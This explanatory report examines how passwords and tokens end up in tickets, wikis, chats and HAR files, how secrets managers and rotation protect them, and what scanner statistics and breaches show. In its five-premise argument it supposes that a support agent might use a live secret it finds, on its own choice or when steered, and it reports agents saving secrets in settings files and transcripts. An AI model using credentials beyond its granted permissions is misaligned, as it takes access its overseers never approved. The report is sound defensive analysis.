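# Secrets in tickets, wiki pages and chats, and the risk of letting AI agents read them

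## Secrets, secrets managers and work artifacts

Staff sometimes leave passwords and access keys in support tickets, bug reports, wiki pages and chat logs, where anyone who can open the record can read them. Companies now also connect AI systems to their ticket queues and wikis to answer questions from these records, so the AI systems can read the passwords and keys too.

Suppose a software company sets up an AI system to answer customers' support questions. The system can write replies and read every ticket the company has closed, because the old tickets hold most of the answers. It has no access to the secrets manager, the guarded store where the company keeps its passwords. But four years ago, an engineer pasted the customer database password into a ticket about a failed data export so that a colleague could rerun the job, and nobody has changed the password since. The AI system can therefore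 read a working password to the customer database, even though an administrator checking its permissions would see only that it can read tickets and write replies.

### What a secret is, and who can use it

A secret is a string that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a private key, a session token or an API key (the string a program sends to identify itself to another program). The database password in the ticket is an example. *What is Vault?*, a product page by HashiCorp, which sells software for storing secrets, defines a secret more broadly as anything to which one wants to control access tightly. That would include a key that decrypts a file but doesn't log anyone in. The narrower definition suits the case of the ticket, where the problem is that a system will accept the string as proof of identity.

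How long a secret stays useful matters as much as what it opens. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes short-term authentication secrets, which help an attacker only for a limited period, from long-term ones, which allow impersonation until someone manually resets them. A six-digit login code in a four-year-old ticket is therefore harmless, but a database password of the same age may still be harmful.

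A bearer credential is a secret that works for whoever presents it, without further proof of identity. An access token for a cloud storage account, for example, works as well from a stranger's laptop as from the owner's. The term comes from web standards, where *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other possessor can. In the usual exchange, a program sends a web request with an added line containing the word "Bearer" and the token. The server checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the data. It doesn't check how the sender got the token, which is why Jones and Hardt call keeping tokens from unintended parties the primary security consideration.

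Many secrets are not bearer credentials. For example, if an email account requires both a password and a code from the owner's phone, a stranger who has only the password can't log in. The session token created after login can be riskier. NIST describes a session as starting when the user authenticates and continuing because the user's software can present a session secret tied to that login. After a person enters a password and a phone code, the session token in the browser therefore serves as proof of both. Unless the service has tied the token to one device, anyone who copies it can use the logged-in account without entering either.

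Private keys work differently. In what NIST calls a challenge-response protocol, the system sends a random value and the other side uses its key to compute an answer, so the key is never sent. An eavesdropper on the line therefore can't capture the key, but anyone who reads a ticket into which someone has pasted it can compute the answers too.

Many of a company's secrets belong to programs. A service account is an account for a program, such as the one a nightly billing job uses to log in to the database. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program that authenticates as a service account can access everything that account has permission to reach. No person is there to answer a phone prompt when the program logs in, so the account's secrets tend to be bearer credentials.

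A live secret is one that the system it belongs to still accepts. The password in the ticket is live until someone changes it. The ticket looks the same after the change, so a reader has to check with the system to find out whether the password is still live. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a server that receives an expired or revoked token replies with the error code "invalid_token". Some software does this check automatically. For example, *Validity checks*, a feature of the code-hosting service GitHub, test whether a secret found by GitHub's secret scanner is still active. A secret scanner is a program that searches text for strings likely to be secrets.

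### What a secrets manager provides

A secrets manager stores secrets, gives them only to approved people and programs, and logs each request. For example, a nightly billing job can get the database password from the manager each time it runs, so the password doesn't have to be in the job's code.

In HashiCorp's Vault, for example, a client (a person, machine or application) first supplies information to show who it is. Vault checks this against a trusted outside source, such as GitHub or the company's staff directory. It then matches the client to a policy, a set of rules listing the paths in the store that the client may use and what it may do there. Vault gives the client a token tied to that policy, and the client uses it to fetch the secrets it needs.

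This arrangement gives the company three things. The first is a set of access rules for each secret. In the equivalent product from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an administrator writes policies that control which users and applications can access which secrets, so the billing job can fetch the database password but not the payroll key.

A secrets manager can also keep a log, which HashiCorp describes as an audit trail that preserves the history of what each client did. The log helps find culprits. After an intrusion, a record of who read what also makes it possible for Vault to revoke every secret that a particular user has read.

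A secrets manager also makes it much easier to rotate secrets, because programs fetch the current value when they need it. Rotation replaces a secret with a new one and revokes the old one, which then stops working. For example, a database gets a new password, the billing job fetches it from the manager, and the database refuses the old password. An administrator can also revoke a secret without replacing it, for instance by deleting an API key so that the next request that uses it fails. This is quicker than rotation, but any program that still depends on the secret stops working too. *The Art of Protecting Secrets*, by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanners, calls deactivated credentials a common source of outages. AWS offers rotation on a schedule or on demand. Vault can also create a new credential when a client requests one, then revoke it when its lease runs out.

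### What a pasted copy loses

Now the engineer fetches the database password from the manager, quite properly, and pastes it into the ticket.

When someone copies a password from a secrets manager into a ticket, the manager's access rules don't apply to the copy. The manager still lets only a handful of people and programs fetch the password, but the whole support department, perhaps some contractors, and the AI system can read the ticket. Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?* describes the same effect in code repositories, where anyone with read access can use a secret to reach the outside service with the privileges of the person who left it there.

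Vault's log records the engineer's request for the database password four years ago, but not who has since opened the ticket containing a copy of it. The ticketing service may record who viewed the ticket, but its entries would show only that somebody opened a ticket about a failed export, not that they obtained a password. Vault can revoke all the secrets a suspected intruder has read through it, but this does not cover the copy in the ticket.

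Rotation still gives some protection after a secret has been copied out of the manager. If the manager rotates the database password next week, the copy in the ticket stops working even though everyone has forgotten it, which is about the best protection available against a forgotten copy. This works only if the manager holds the secret and rotation invalidates the old value. The manager can't rotate a password that an engineer created by hand and typed straight into a ticket, and some kinds of rotation invalidate the old secret only after a delay.

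AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* describes a strategy with alternating users, in which a password keeps working after the next rotation. The database has two users with the same permissions, and each rotation changes the password of only one of them. If the company rotates every 30 days, a password set on day 0 is the current one until day 30, when the other user gets a new password and that one becomes current. The password from day 0 still works until day 60, when the rotation returns to the first user and overwrites it. A copy pasted on day 0 therefore works for 60 days. AWS has a good reason for the overlap, since an application that asks for the password during a rotation still gets a valid one. But someone who reads "rotates every 30 days" in a security policy will probably assume that a leaked password works for 30 days at most.

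This is also why GitGuardian writes that after a leak "rotation does nothing". By rotation it means replacing a secret, which may leave the old one working, so it advises revoking the leaked credential first and replacing it afterwards. Even if rotation includes revoking the old secret, a rotation schedule is no substitute for responding to a known leak. The company whose ticket contains the secret can respond only if it knows about the leak, and the ticket looks like any other closed ticket.

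### Work artifacts, and the agents that read them

A work artifact is a record left by everyday work, such as a ticket, bug report, incident note, wiki page, chat message or attachment. These records are kept in services built for sharing information among colleagues. According to HashiCorp's post *How to stop secret exposure in your collaboration platforms*, users sometimes put secrets in project management tools, chat platforms, helpdesk systems and architecture documentation to save time, although these are not safe places for sensitive data. Its author admits to having done so.

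*Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) describes bug reports as a mix of plain language, logs, shell commands, error messages and example credentials. A made-up password in an example can look just like a real one.

An agent is an AI system that reads material and takes actions through tools to complete a task. The support system in the example is an agent that reads a customer's question, searches old tickets for similar problems and sends a reply. It reaches those tickets through a connector, a link that lets an agent read or write in a service such as Slack, Jira or Salesforce. With a Jira connector, an agent can search a company's issue tracker and add a comment. An administrator approving an agent would naturally check the list of its connectors and their permissions. In the example, that list is accurate but doesn't include what the tickets contain.

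Companies also worry about AI agents reading text that is confidential but not secret in this sense. Tickets hold customers' addresses and complaints, and wiki pages may hold sales plans. A leaked salary figure may embarrass the company or help a rival recruit, but it doesn't give anyone access to a computer system. Someone with a leaked key can copy the customer table, delete it or run up a bill, depending on what the key allows. A leaked key is also easier to deal with, because the company can revoke it within minutes and make it useless, whereas it can't make people forget a salary they have read.

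Whether confidential text is a secret depends on whether a system gives access to someone who presents it. Passwords, keys and tokens are clearly secrets, since they have no other use. A few items are secrets in some places but not in others. Some organisations check a caller's identity by asking for personal details, which NIST calls knowledge-based verification. A customer's date of birth is ordinary confidential text in most places, but it works rather like a password at a help desk that accepts it as proof of identity.

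### The argument in five premises

The central claim about agents is that one with broad read access to work artifacts may hold far more power than its permissions list shows, even if it has no access to a secrets manager. It rests on five premises:

1. Work artifacts contain secrets.
2. Some of those secrets are live.
3. A reader with ordinary access to the artifacts can find them.
4. Possession of a live secret is enough to use it.
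5. An agent may use a secret it has found, either by its own choice in the course of a task or because someone steers it into doing so.

The first four are not specific to AI. They apply equally to a contractor with a login to the ticketing service. If they are true, the contractor's effective access (everything a reader can reach, including by using the live secrets in what it can read) already includes the customer database. Only the fifth implies that the agent might use the access it has. Someone could accept the other four and still think the support agent is safe, because they expect it to ignore the password for as long as it runs.

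The second and third premises need to hold for only one secret, but it must be the same secret for both. A reader who finds a live password among twenty dead ones can still get into the database. A live password in a blurred screenshot that no search turns up gives nobody more access in practice.

The fourth premise is strictly true only of bearer credentials, and even those work only if the holder can reach the system that accepts them. A database may refuse connections from outside the company's network, and an agent that only has tools for reading tickets and writing replies cannot connect to a database. The agent could still copy the password into a reply, and the recipient may be able to connect.

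## How secrets get into tickets, pages and chats

Most secrets reach tickets inside something else, usually program output that a colleague needs to diagnose a fault. HashiCorp's *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl, and how attackers exploit them* lists common sources: troubleshooting logs in Slack messages, code snippets and environment variables in Jira tickets, setup steps on wiki pages, and log or configuration files that people upload for convenience. HashiCorp sells a scanner for these places and gives no figures for how often each happens, but it is easy to see how each could happen at the software company with the failed export.

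### Secrets inside pasted output

When the export fails, the program writes a log, which is a running record of what it did, and a stack trace, which lists the functions it was running at the time. Developers often make programs log the whole request as well, because that helps them reproduce the fault. If the request carried a token, so does the log:

```
14:02:11 ERROR export failed: 504 from billing
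  at sendRequest (client.js:88)
  at runExport (export.js:31)
  request headers: accept=text/csv, authorization=Bearer EXAMPLE-81f2
```

An engineer who pastes this trace into a ticket is probably looking at the first line. The token is at the end of the last line, which in a real trace can be hundreds of lines further down.

Next, a colleague asks how to reproduce the error. The usual answer is a command for curl, a tool that sends web requests from the command line:

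```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-81f2" billing.internal/exports/1182
```

The part after "-H" is the authorization header, which contains a bearer credential. The engineer could blank it out, but without a live credential the colleague would get a login error instead of the one they are trying to investigate.

If the fault seems to lie in the database, the engineer may paste the connection string, the line that tells a program how to reach it:

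```
host=db1.internal port=5432 dbname=customers user=export_job password=EXAMPLE-maple-42
```

A password alone doesn't show what it opens, but a connection string also gives the server, database and user name, so anyone who can reach that server over the network has everything they need to log in.

An environment dump can expose several secrets at once. Many programs take their settings from environment variables, named values that the program receives when it starts. This is a sensible way to keep passwords out of the code. But if someone asks which settings the export job is using, the command that prints them prints all of them:

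```
LOG_LEVEL=debug
REGION=eu-west
DB_PASSWORD=EXAMPLE-maple-42
PAYMENTS_KEY=EXAMPLE-5d90
```

The colleague wanted to know the log level and now has the database password and the payments key too.

Screenshots can expose secrets in the same way. Suppose the engineer captures an error message in a cloud provider's control panel, and the settings page behind the message shows "API key: EXAMPLE-5d90". An ordinary text search won't find the key unless the ticketing service runs text recognition on attachments, but an agent that can interpret images can read it directly from the screenshot.

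### Secrets that people share on purpose

Sometimes the secret is the whole point of the message. A team that wants new colleagues to get started quickly may write a setup page like this one:

> To open the test site, log in as demo-admin with the password EXAMPLE-heron-9. Ask Priya if it doesn't work.

Shared passwords on setup pages are probably more likely to still work than those in old tickets, because people keep the pages up to date. If Priya changes the password, she has to update the page, or every new starter will ask her for the new one.

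During an outage, speed matters more. Someone with access to the secrets manager may post a key in the incident channel, the chat room where staff coordinate the repair:

> Payments key so you can restart the worker: EXAMPLE-5d90. I'll rotate it tomorrow.

During an outage, someone may paste a key into a ticket or chat to avoid waiting for a colleague to be approved in the secrets manager. They may well intend to rotate the key later, but once the outage is over, rotation could break the service that the team has just repaired.

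### What a HAR file contains

Customers add secrets too, often because support staff ask for a recording of the problem. A HAR (HTTP Archive) file records the traffic between a browser and the sites it visits. In *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, David Bradbury explains that support staff at Okta, which provides login services, request these files to replicate the customer's browser activity. He wrote this after an intruder viewed files that customers had uploaded to Okta's support system.

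The file is plain text. It names the browser, lists the pages visited, and then gives a list of entries, each holding one request and the server's response. A shortened entry for the failed export might look like this:

```
"startedDateTime": "2026-03-04T14:02:11Z",
"time": 30012,
"request": {
  "method": "POST",
  "headers": [{"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=EXAMPLE-c71e"}],
  "cookies": [{"name": "session", "value": "EXAMPLE-c71e"}],
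  "postData": {"text": "format=csv"}
},
"response": {
  "status": 504,
  "headers": [{"name": "Set-Cookie", "value": "session=EXAMPLE-d802"}],
  "content": {"text": "Export timed out"}
}
```

A cookie is a small piece of text that a site gives the browser, which sends it back with later requests. Sites commonly use a cookie to carry the session token, as in this case.

| Field | What it records | Secrets it may hold |
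|---|---|---|
| Request: url, queryString | The address, and any values after the question mark | Tokens in the address, as in many password-reset links |
| Request: headers | Lines the browser sent ahead of the data | The session token after "Cookie"; a bearer token after "Authorization" |
| Request: cookies | The same cookies, as separate names and values | The session token again |
| Request: postData | Whatever the user submitted | The user name and password, if the recording includes the login |
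| Response: headers, cookies | Lines the server sent back | A new session token after "Set-Cookie" |
| Response: content | The page or data itself | Access tokens that a login service returns as data |
| startedDateTime, time, timings | When the request began and how long it took | Normally none |

To investigate a slow export, the support engineer mainly needs the status and timings, which are harmless. But the browser sends the session token with every request to the site, so a recording of 80 such requests contains the token 160 times, once under headers and once under cookies for each request. Some browsers now leave cookies and authorization headers out of the file unless the user asks for them, but the file can still include a token that appears in an address or in the response content.

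The token is also likely to be still valid when it arrives, since the customer was logged in while making the recording. Bradbury recommends removing all credentials, cookies and session tokens before sharing a file.

### How one paste becomes many copies

Suppose the engineer pastes the connection string as a comment on the ticket. Six colleagues follow the ticket, so the ticketing service emails the comment to each of them. An integration also posts new comments to the support team's chat channel. Within a minute there are eight readable copies: the comment, the six emails and the chat message. The ticketing and chat services both add the text to their search indexes. That night, backup jobs copy both systems, and on Friday someone exports the month's tickets to a spreadsheet for the analytics team.

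Different people can read each of these copies. The chat channel may include contractors who have no login to the ticketing service, and the analytics team may never have needed to open a support ticket.

Now the engineer notices the mistake and edits the comment. Many services keep the earlier text in an edit history, where a colleague can still open it. Deleting the comment may remove the history too, and the search index should eventually drop the text. But the emails are already in six mailboxes, the spreadsheet doesn't change, and the chat message is a separate record that stays unless the integration also passes on deletions. If the company keeps its backups for 90 days, the password stays in them for about that long, and restoring one would put the comment back in the ticket.

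Only revoking the password makes all of these copies useless, but people often delete one and stop there. In November 2025, the security firm Flare scanned Docker Hub, a site where developers publish packaged programs called container images. According to Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets*, about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret within two days, but 75% failed to revoke or rotate the key behind it.

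Copies of a secret can also last a long time in container images. These images consist of layers, and HashiCorp points out that a secret deleted in a later layer can remain readable in an older one. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found a single token for Cloudflare, a web services company, in 559 versions of one image. Deleting the original file from the developer's project did not change those versions.

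### Secrets that agents write down

Agents add to the store of secrets because they keep records of their work. A transcript holds the conversation with the user, the commands the agent ran and their output. A memory file holds notes for the agent's later sessions, and a handoff note explains to the next person or agent how to continue the work. An agent that ends a task by writing "to rerun the export, use this command", with a password in the command, copies the password for the same reason the engineer did. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found secrets in all of these kinds of record among files that developers had put on GitHub.

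Most of Apiiro's study concerned a settings file written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approval as a rule in the project folder. The rule can be a general pattern or the exact command, including any password in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives a sample rule that is a whole curl command, including the header with the token.

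To keep this file private, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that git, the program that tracks changes to code, leaves out of uploads. But the list applies only to one user on one machine. If someone copies the project to another laptop, or if git is already tracking the file, the file is uploaded with the rest of the code.

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories (project folders with their history). The company counted a value as a real secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public server, according to IT Post's Japanese article *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026). By this test, 1,122 files, or 1.1%, held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords.

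Press reports often lead with a larger figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains that this total also includes older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts. Dividing 2,539 by 104,185 would therefore give a misleading rate.

Deleting a secret from a file can leave copies in older versions. IT Post reports 734 secrets that were no longer in the current file but were still in the project's history. It also reports 211 forks, which are copies of a project under someone else's account, that held the same secrets as the originals. The median file with a secret had been in its repository for 217 days.

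Apiiro, which sells security products, didn't test whether the secrets worked, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian did test secrets in a separate count covering everything uploaded since January 2025. Infobae reports that 5,343 of the 31,088 secrets in that count worked when GitGuardian detected them.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed the cause, arguing that because Claude Code excludes the file when it creates it, people must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian found evidence against manual creation. It checked about 3,000 appearances, and every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Who uploaded the files is less clear. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had modified the file, but a developer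 may still have decided to publish it.

Apiiro's count covers only public files on GitHub, so it can't give a rate for tickets, wiki pages or chats. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, and only 63 organisations were affected. The result may not apply to other agents either, since Claude Code was the only one of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared that it confirmed saves full commands to a project file by default. The rate also varies with where the file is found. In April 2026 the security firm Lakera found it in 428 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of the files, about one in 13, contained secrets.

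The study shows that an agent can store a secret without anyone asking it to, because it saves a command word for word. An agent with permission to comment on tickets could do the same in a ticket comment.

### Agents that carry secrets between departments

Mimecast, a security company, claims that approved agents are already spreading secrets around companies. In an IT-Online article, its vice-president Heino Gevers describes an employee who pastes a key into a shared workspace. Later, another department connects its AI assistant to the same Slack channel or Jira project, and the assistant indexes the content. The key is now in the second team's tool history, though "nobody passed the credential on deliberately".

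Whether an AI assistant makes another copy of a key posted in Slack depends on how the assistant works. If it searches Slack afresh for each question and saves nothing, the assistant can read the key, but the key stays in one place. If it builds its own index or keeps its transcripts, it creates a new copy, which may remain after the Slack message is deleted.

Gevers also describes staff onboarding, where one agent collects personnel data and passes it to others that set up accounts. He says the agents pass credentials along at each step. This also depends on the design, because a company could give each agent its own service account so that the agents wouldn't need to share secrets.

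The article reports that more than 70% of security decision makers expect attacks on platforms such as Slack and Teams to hurt their business in 2026, and that 38% of South African organisations rely solely on the security built into their collaboration tools. Both figures are survey answers about expectations and precautions, and neither counts secrets that agents copied. Mimecast may have better evidence, since its paper *Securing the agentic enterprise* draws partly on customer telemetry, but Gevers cites none of it. Mimecast also sells a product that tracks which agents can access which data. In its count, Apiiro found agents storing secrets from their own work, which supports part of the claim, but it didn't look at whether those secrets then moved to another department.

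## How many secrets there are and how many still work

A password in a ticket gives a reader extra access only if the reader finds it and it still works. GitGuardian publishes figures on how often its scanners find secrets in tickets, wikis and chats, and on how long leaked secrets keep working. It sells those scanners, so it benefits from alarming numbers, and some of its best-known figures don't measure what their wording suggests.

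### Secrets found outside code

In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 68% of the incidents from 2025 involved secrets that appeared only in code. Another 28% involved secrets that appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, which a company scanning only its code would have missed. The remaining 4% involved secrets that appeared in both. Each incident represents one distinct secret, so a key pasted into six tickets counts once.

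These percentages show where GitGuardian found secrets, not how likely a ticket is to contain one. They also depend on what customers asked the company to scan. GitGuardian's *Bring Your Own Source* puts the total at 366,000 code repositories, 120,000 messaging sources, 25,000 documentation sources and 24,000 ticketing sources. A customer that connects only its code can add to the 68% but not to the 28%. If every customer also connected its tickets and chats, the share outside code would probably be higher.

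The company believes the overlap is small because staff keep secrets out of code by using a secrets manager, then paste the same secrets into chats. The scanner's settings may also make the overlap look smaller than it is. According to GitGuardian's *Integrate Jira Cloud*, the detector for generic passwords is off in Jira to avoid false alarms, so a bare password that appears in both a configuration file and a Jira ticket may count as a code-only secret.

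It's unclear how far the split applies to other companies. The 2026 report's figures come from public GitHub by default, according to its method notes, but a count of Slack messages must have another source, presumably GitGuardian's customers. GitGuardian doesn't say how many customers the split covers, how large they are or which tools they connected. Companies that buy a secret scanner may also have had a worse problem than most, or be more careful.

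GitGuardian also rated 56.7% of the tool-only incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of the code-only ones. The gap is 13 percentage points, which makes tool-only incidents about 30% more likely to be rated critical. The "13% more likely" in the report's summary is a mistake.

The company rates a secret as "critical" when its own software gives it a risk score of at least 85 out of 100. The software that helps rank incidents considers the secret's type, age, number of copies and location. If "location" includes the kind of tool, a secret may score higher partly because it was in Slack, and the scoring itself would then explain some of the gap. The company says the gap exists because people share secrets in these tools during urgent repairs, whereas colleagues and automatic checks review most code. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it from the scores.

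A year earlier, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) put the share labelled "highly critical or urgent" at 38% for collaboration tools and 31% for code. Collaboration tools had the higher share in both reports. Because the label changed, the rise from 38% to 56.7% is weak evidence that secrets in these tools have become more dangerous.

### Whether 6.1% of Jira tickets contain a secret

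The 2025 report also gives rates for each tool. They come from the workspaces of GitGuardian's customers, and the report doesn't state how many customers there were. The first three columns below restate GitGuardian's table, and the last multiplies the rate by the number of units:

| Tool | Share with a secret | Units per customer | Affected units per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 2.4% of channels | 1,500 channels | 36 |
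| Confluence | 0.5% of spaces | 400 spaces | 2 |
| Jira | 6.1% of tickets | 150 projects | 9, if the rate is for projects |

A Confluence space is a group of wiki pages, and a Jira project is a collection of tickets that can number in the thousands. The rate and the count use the same unit for Slack and Confluence, but for Jira the rate is for tickets and the count is for projects. GitGuardian (2025) also wrote "tickets" in its post announcing the report.

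The 6.1% for Jira is probably a share of projects, not tickets. The table's caption describes the rates as the share of "sources" with at least one secret incident, and GitGuardian's Jira scanner monitors projects. The table also rates the likelihood of finding secrets as very high for Slack, high for Jira and moderate for Confluence, which matches the order of the counts of 36 channels, 9 projects and 2 spaces. If 6.1% of tickets held a secret, a company with 20,000 tickets would have 1,220 tickets with secrets, and Jira would surely rank first.

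The figures in *Bring Your Own Source* also suggest that a Jira source is a project. GitGuardian counts 10 million secrets in 24,000 ticketing sources, or more than 400 per source, which is far too many for a single ticket.

The published figures aren't enough to work out the rate per ticket. If the 6.1% refers to projects, the rate could be very low. For example, if each project has 1,000 tickets and each affected project has only one ticket with a secret, about 6 tickets in 100,000 contain one. The count of 10 million secrets suggests a much higher rate, but it probably includes repeats, such as automatic alerts that write the same key into many tickets.

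They probably leave out many secrets too. An earlier version of GitGuardian's *Integrate a new Jira Cloud source* allowed only real-time scanning of issues and comments. If the 2025 figures come from real-time scans, they miss anything that people wrote before the customer installed the scanner, such as the four-year-old ticket about the failed export. The current version allows scans of old tickets but still excludes attachments, including the HAR files that customers upload. According to GitGuardian's *Monitored Perimeter Management*, scans of past Slack messages skip direct conversations and archived channels.

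The Jira scanner's lack of a password detector may matter most. In customers' private code, GitGuardian found that 74.4% of secrets were generic, meaning they didn't follow a known provider's format, and 24% of those were passwords, so passwords made up about 18% of all the secrets there. If tickets contain a similar mix, the scanner misses nearly a fifth of the secrets in them. The share may be higher because people type passwords into tickets for colleagues to use.

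False alarms, by contrast, inflate the count. The company accepts that about 20% of what its generic detectors flag won't be real secrets. It filters many of these out of its public GitHub figures, but doesn't say whether it did the same for Slack, Confluence and Jira.

None of this casts much doubt on the first premise, that work artifacts contain secrets. Even on the lower reading of the figures, the average customer has 36 Slack channels and 9 Jira projects with at least one suspected secret, and many would remain even if a fifth of these were false alarms.

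### How many still work

The most quoted figure on live secrets comes from public GitHub. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and just over 64% still worked. A year earlier, the figure was nearly 70%.

One of the report's headings describes this as 64% of secrets leaked in 2022, but the figure covers only secrets that were confirmed to work that year. If a scanner found 1,000 secrets in 2022 and confirmed that 100 of them worked, 64 of those 100 would still work four years later, not the 640 implied by the heading.

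Owners who revoke a leaked secret seem to do so early. Among secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them, 77% of those from 2025 were still valid, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. These are different groups of secrets, so the comparison is rough, but the share still valid drops more in the first year or so than over the next three.

Secrets in tickets could stay valid for more or less time than these. When a key appears on public GitHub, GitGuardian emails the person who published it, and some providers are notified automatically and cancel it. Thieves may also alert the owner by using the key. None of this happens when a key is in a private ticket. But tickets also contain session tokens from HAR files, and many of these tokens expire within hours or days. Companies may also rotate their passwords more often than hobbyists replace keys in old projects.

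For a reader of tickets, the important figure is the share of working secrets among all those there, including any that were invalid from the start. GitGuardian has measured this share in several places other than tickets. Its 2025 report covers Docker Hub, and its 2026 report covers the others, including settings files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages and collected secrets.

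| Where the secrets were | Secrets found | Confirmed live | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public images on Docker Hub | 1,179,475 | 101,186 | 8.6% |
| MCP settings files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 | 8.8% |
| Machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | at least 3,760 | 11% |
| Companies' own GitLab servers, left open to the web | 57,000 | about 6,800 | 12% |
| Companies' own Docker registries, left open to the web | 23,000 | about 3,500 | 15% |

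All five shares are close to one in ten, and the true shares are probably higher. To confirm that a secret works, a scanner has to identify the service it belongs to and connect to that service. It can do this for a key to a well-known cloud service, but not for a bare password or the credentials to a database inside a company's network. According to GitGuardian, 46% of the secrets it considers critical have no such test.

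Of the 57,000 secrets in the GitLab figures, 37,000 were generic. GitGuardian says it can't validate generic secrets automatically, so it's unknown how many of those worked. If all the confirmed live secrets came from the other 20,000, about a third of that group worked.

The share of secrets that still work also depends on the kind of secret. On the open GitLab servers, 47% of cloud credentials worked, but only 4% of data storage credentials did. In Docker images, which are closer to the running system, the figures were 60% and 32%. A ticket about a live outage may be more like the Docker images in this respect, because an engineer trying to restart a payments service needs a key that works.

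In a post on collaboration tools, GitGuardian says that many of the secrets its scanner found in Jira tickets were still valid when found, but it gives no number. In another post, *Bring Your Own Source*, it reports that the median time to fix an incident in messaging and ticketing tools was over 120 days, the longest of any category. The post doesn't define a fix, which could mean that someone revoked the secret or only closed the alert. Academic work such as *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* doesn't come from companies that sell scanners, but it is mainly about how to detect secrets.

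The second premise, that some of the secrets still work, therefore rests on a statement without a number and on measurements from other places. It would still be surprising if the premise were false, because tickets would then have to differ sharply from every place in the table.

### The chance of meeting a live secret

An agent that searches old tickets reads a lot of them, so even a low rate can matter. The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that 6.1% of single tickets hold a secret, as the published wording has it, and that one in ten of those secrets is live. Then 0.61% of tickets hold a live secret, and the chance that any one ticket doesn't is 0.9939. If the tickets are independent of each other, a reader of 100 tickets meets at least one live secret with probability

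1 − (1 − 0.0061)^100 ≈ 46%.

For a reader of 500 tickets, the probability is about 95%.

The 6.1% is probably too high for single tickets, but reading more tickets can offset a lower rate. If the rate is ten times lower, an agent that reads 500 tickets has a 26% chance of finding a live secret. Many companies have closed 5,000 tickets, and an agent that reads that many has a 95% chance.

The same calculation works for projects. Suppose that 6.1% of projects contain exactly one secret and that one in ten secrets is again live, so 0.61% of projects contain a live secret. An agent that can read all 150 projects of an average customer then has a 1 − (1 − 0.0061)^150, or about 60%, chance of having access to at least one live secret. The chance would be higher if some affected projects contained several different secrets.

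The weakest assumption is that each ticket's chance of holding a secret is independent of the others. Secrets cluster because some teams handle far more of them than others. Suppose a company has 20 teams with 500 tickets each, and 61 of the 10,000 tickets hold a live secret. If those 61 are scattered at random, an agent that reads one team's tickets has about a 95% chance of finding a live secret. If the database team wrote all 61, the chance for a randomly chosen team is 5%, but the database team's own agent certainly has access to one. So does any agent that can read all 10,000 tickets, however the secrets are spread.

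Copies of the same secret also lower the chance of finding one that works, because they all stop working at once. Suppose 610 of the 10,000 tickets contain a secret, but it is the same password each time, and there is a 10% chance that it still works. Someone who reads 500 tickets picked at random will almost certainly see the password, but their chance of having one that works is still 10%, however many copies they read.

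GitGuardian's data on the infected machines shows both effects, although the machines held files rather than tickets. Of the 6,943 machines, 56% held ten secrets or fewer and 6% held more than 100. Each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. If tickets are similar, most small sets of tickets contain no useful secrets, but a few contain many.

An agent looks for tickets relevant to its task. If someone asks it why an export failed, it searches for earlier failed exports, and these are the tickets where engineers paste logs and connection strings. It is then probably more likely to read a live secret than the company's average rate implies. An agent that answers questions about invoices will tend to read tickets with fewer secrets, even if it can access the same archive.

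## Breaches in which attackers searched tickets, wikis and chats

The number of live secrets in a company's tickets matters only if someone looks for them. Since 2023, several companies have published accounts of break-ins in which attackers searched for such secrets. As far as these accounts show, people, not AI agents, carried out the break-ins.

News reports often call secrets "compromised" when nobody knows what happened to them after the theft. It helps to separate four stages:

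1. Exposed: someone without permission could read the text containing the secret.
2. Copied: that person took the text away.
3. Tested: they tried the secret to see whether it was live.
4. Used: they entered a system with it and read or changed something there.

Attackers can test whether a key is valid with as little as one request to a service, or they can skip the test and try to log in.

In most of these cases, the attacker first needed a stolen secret to get into the ticketing system or wiki. The stages here apply only to the secrets inside the tickets and pages.

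### Okta's support files, 2023

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder could open files customers had uploaded to Okta's support system, including HAR files containing session tokens. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explains that the intruder used a service account with permission to view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's user name and password were saved in that Google account. Bradbury thinks someone most likely got them by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

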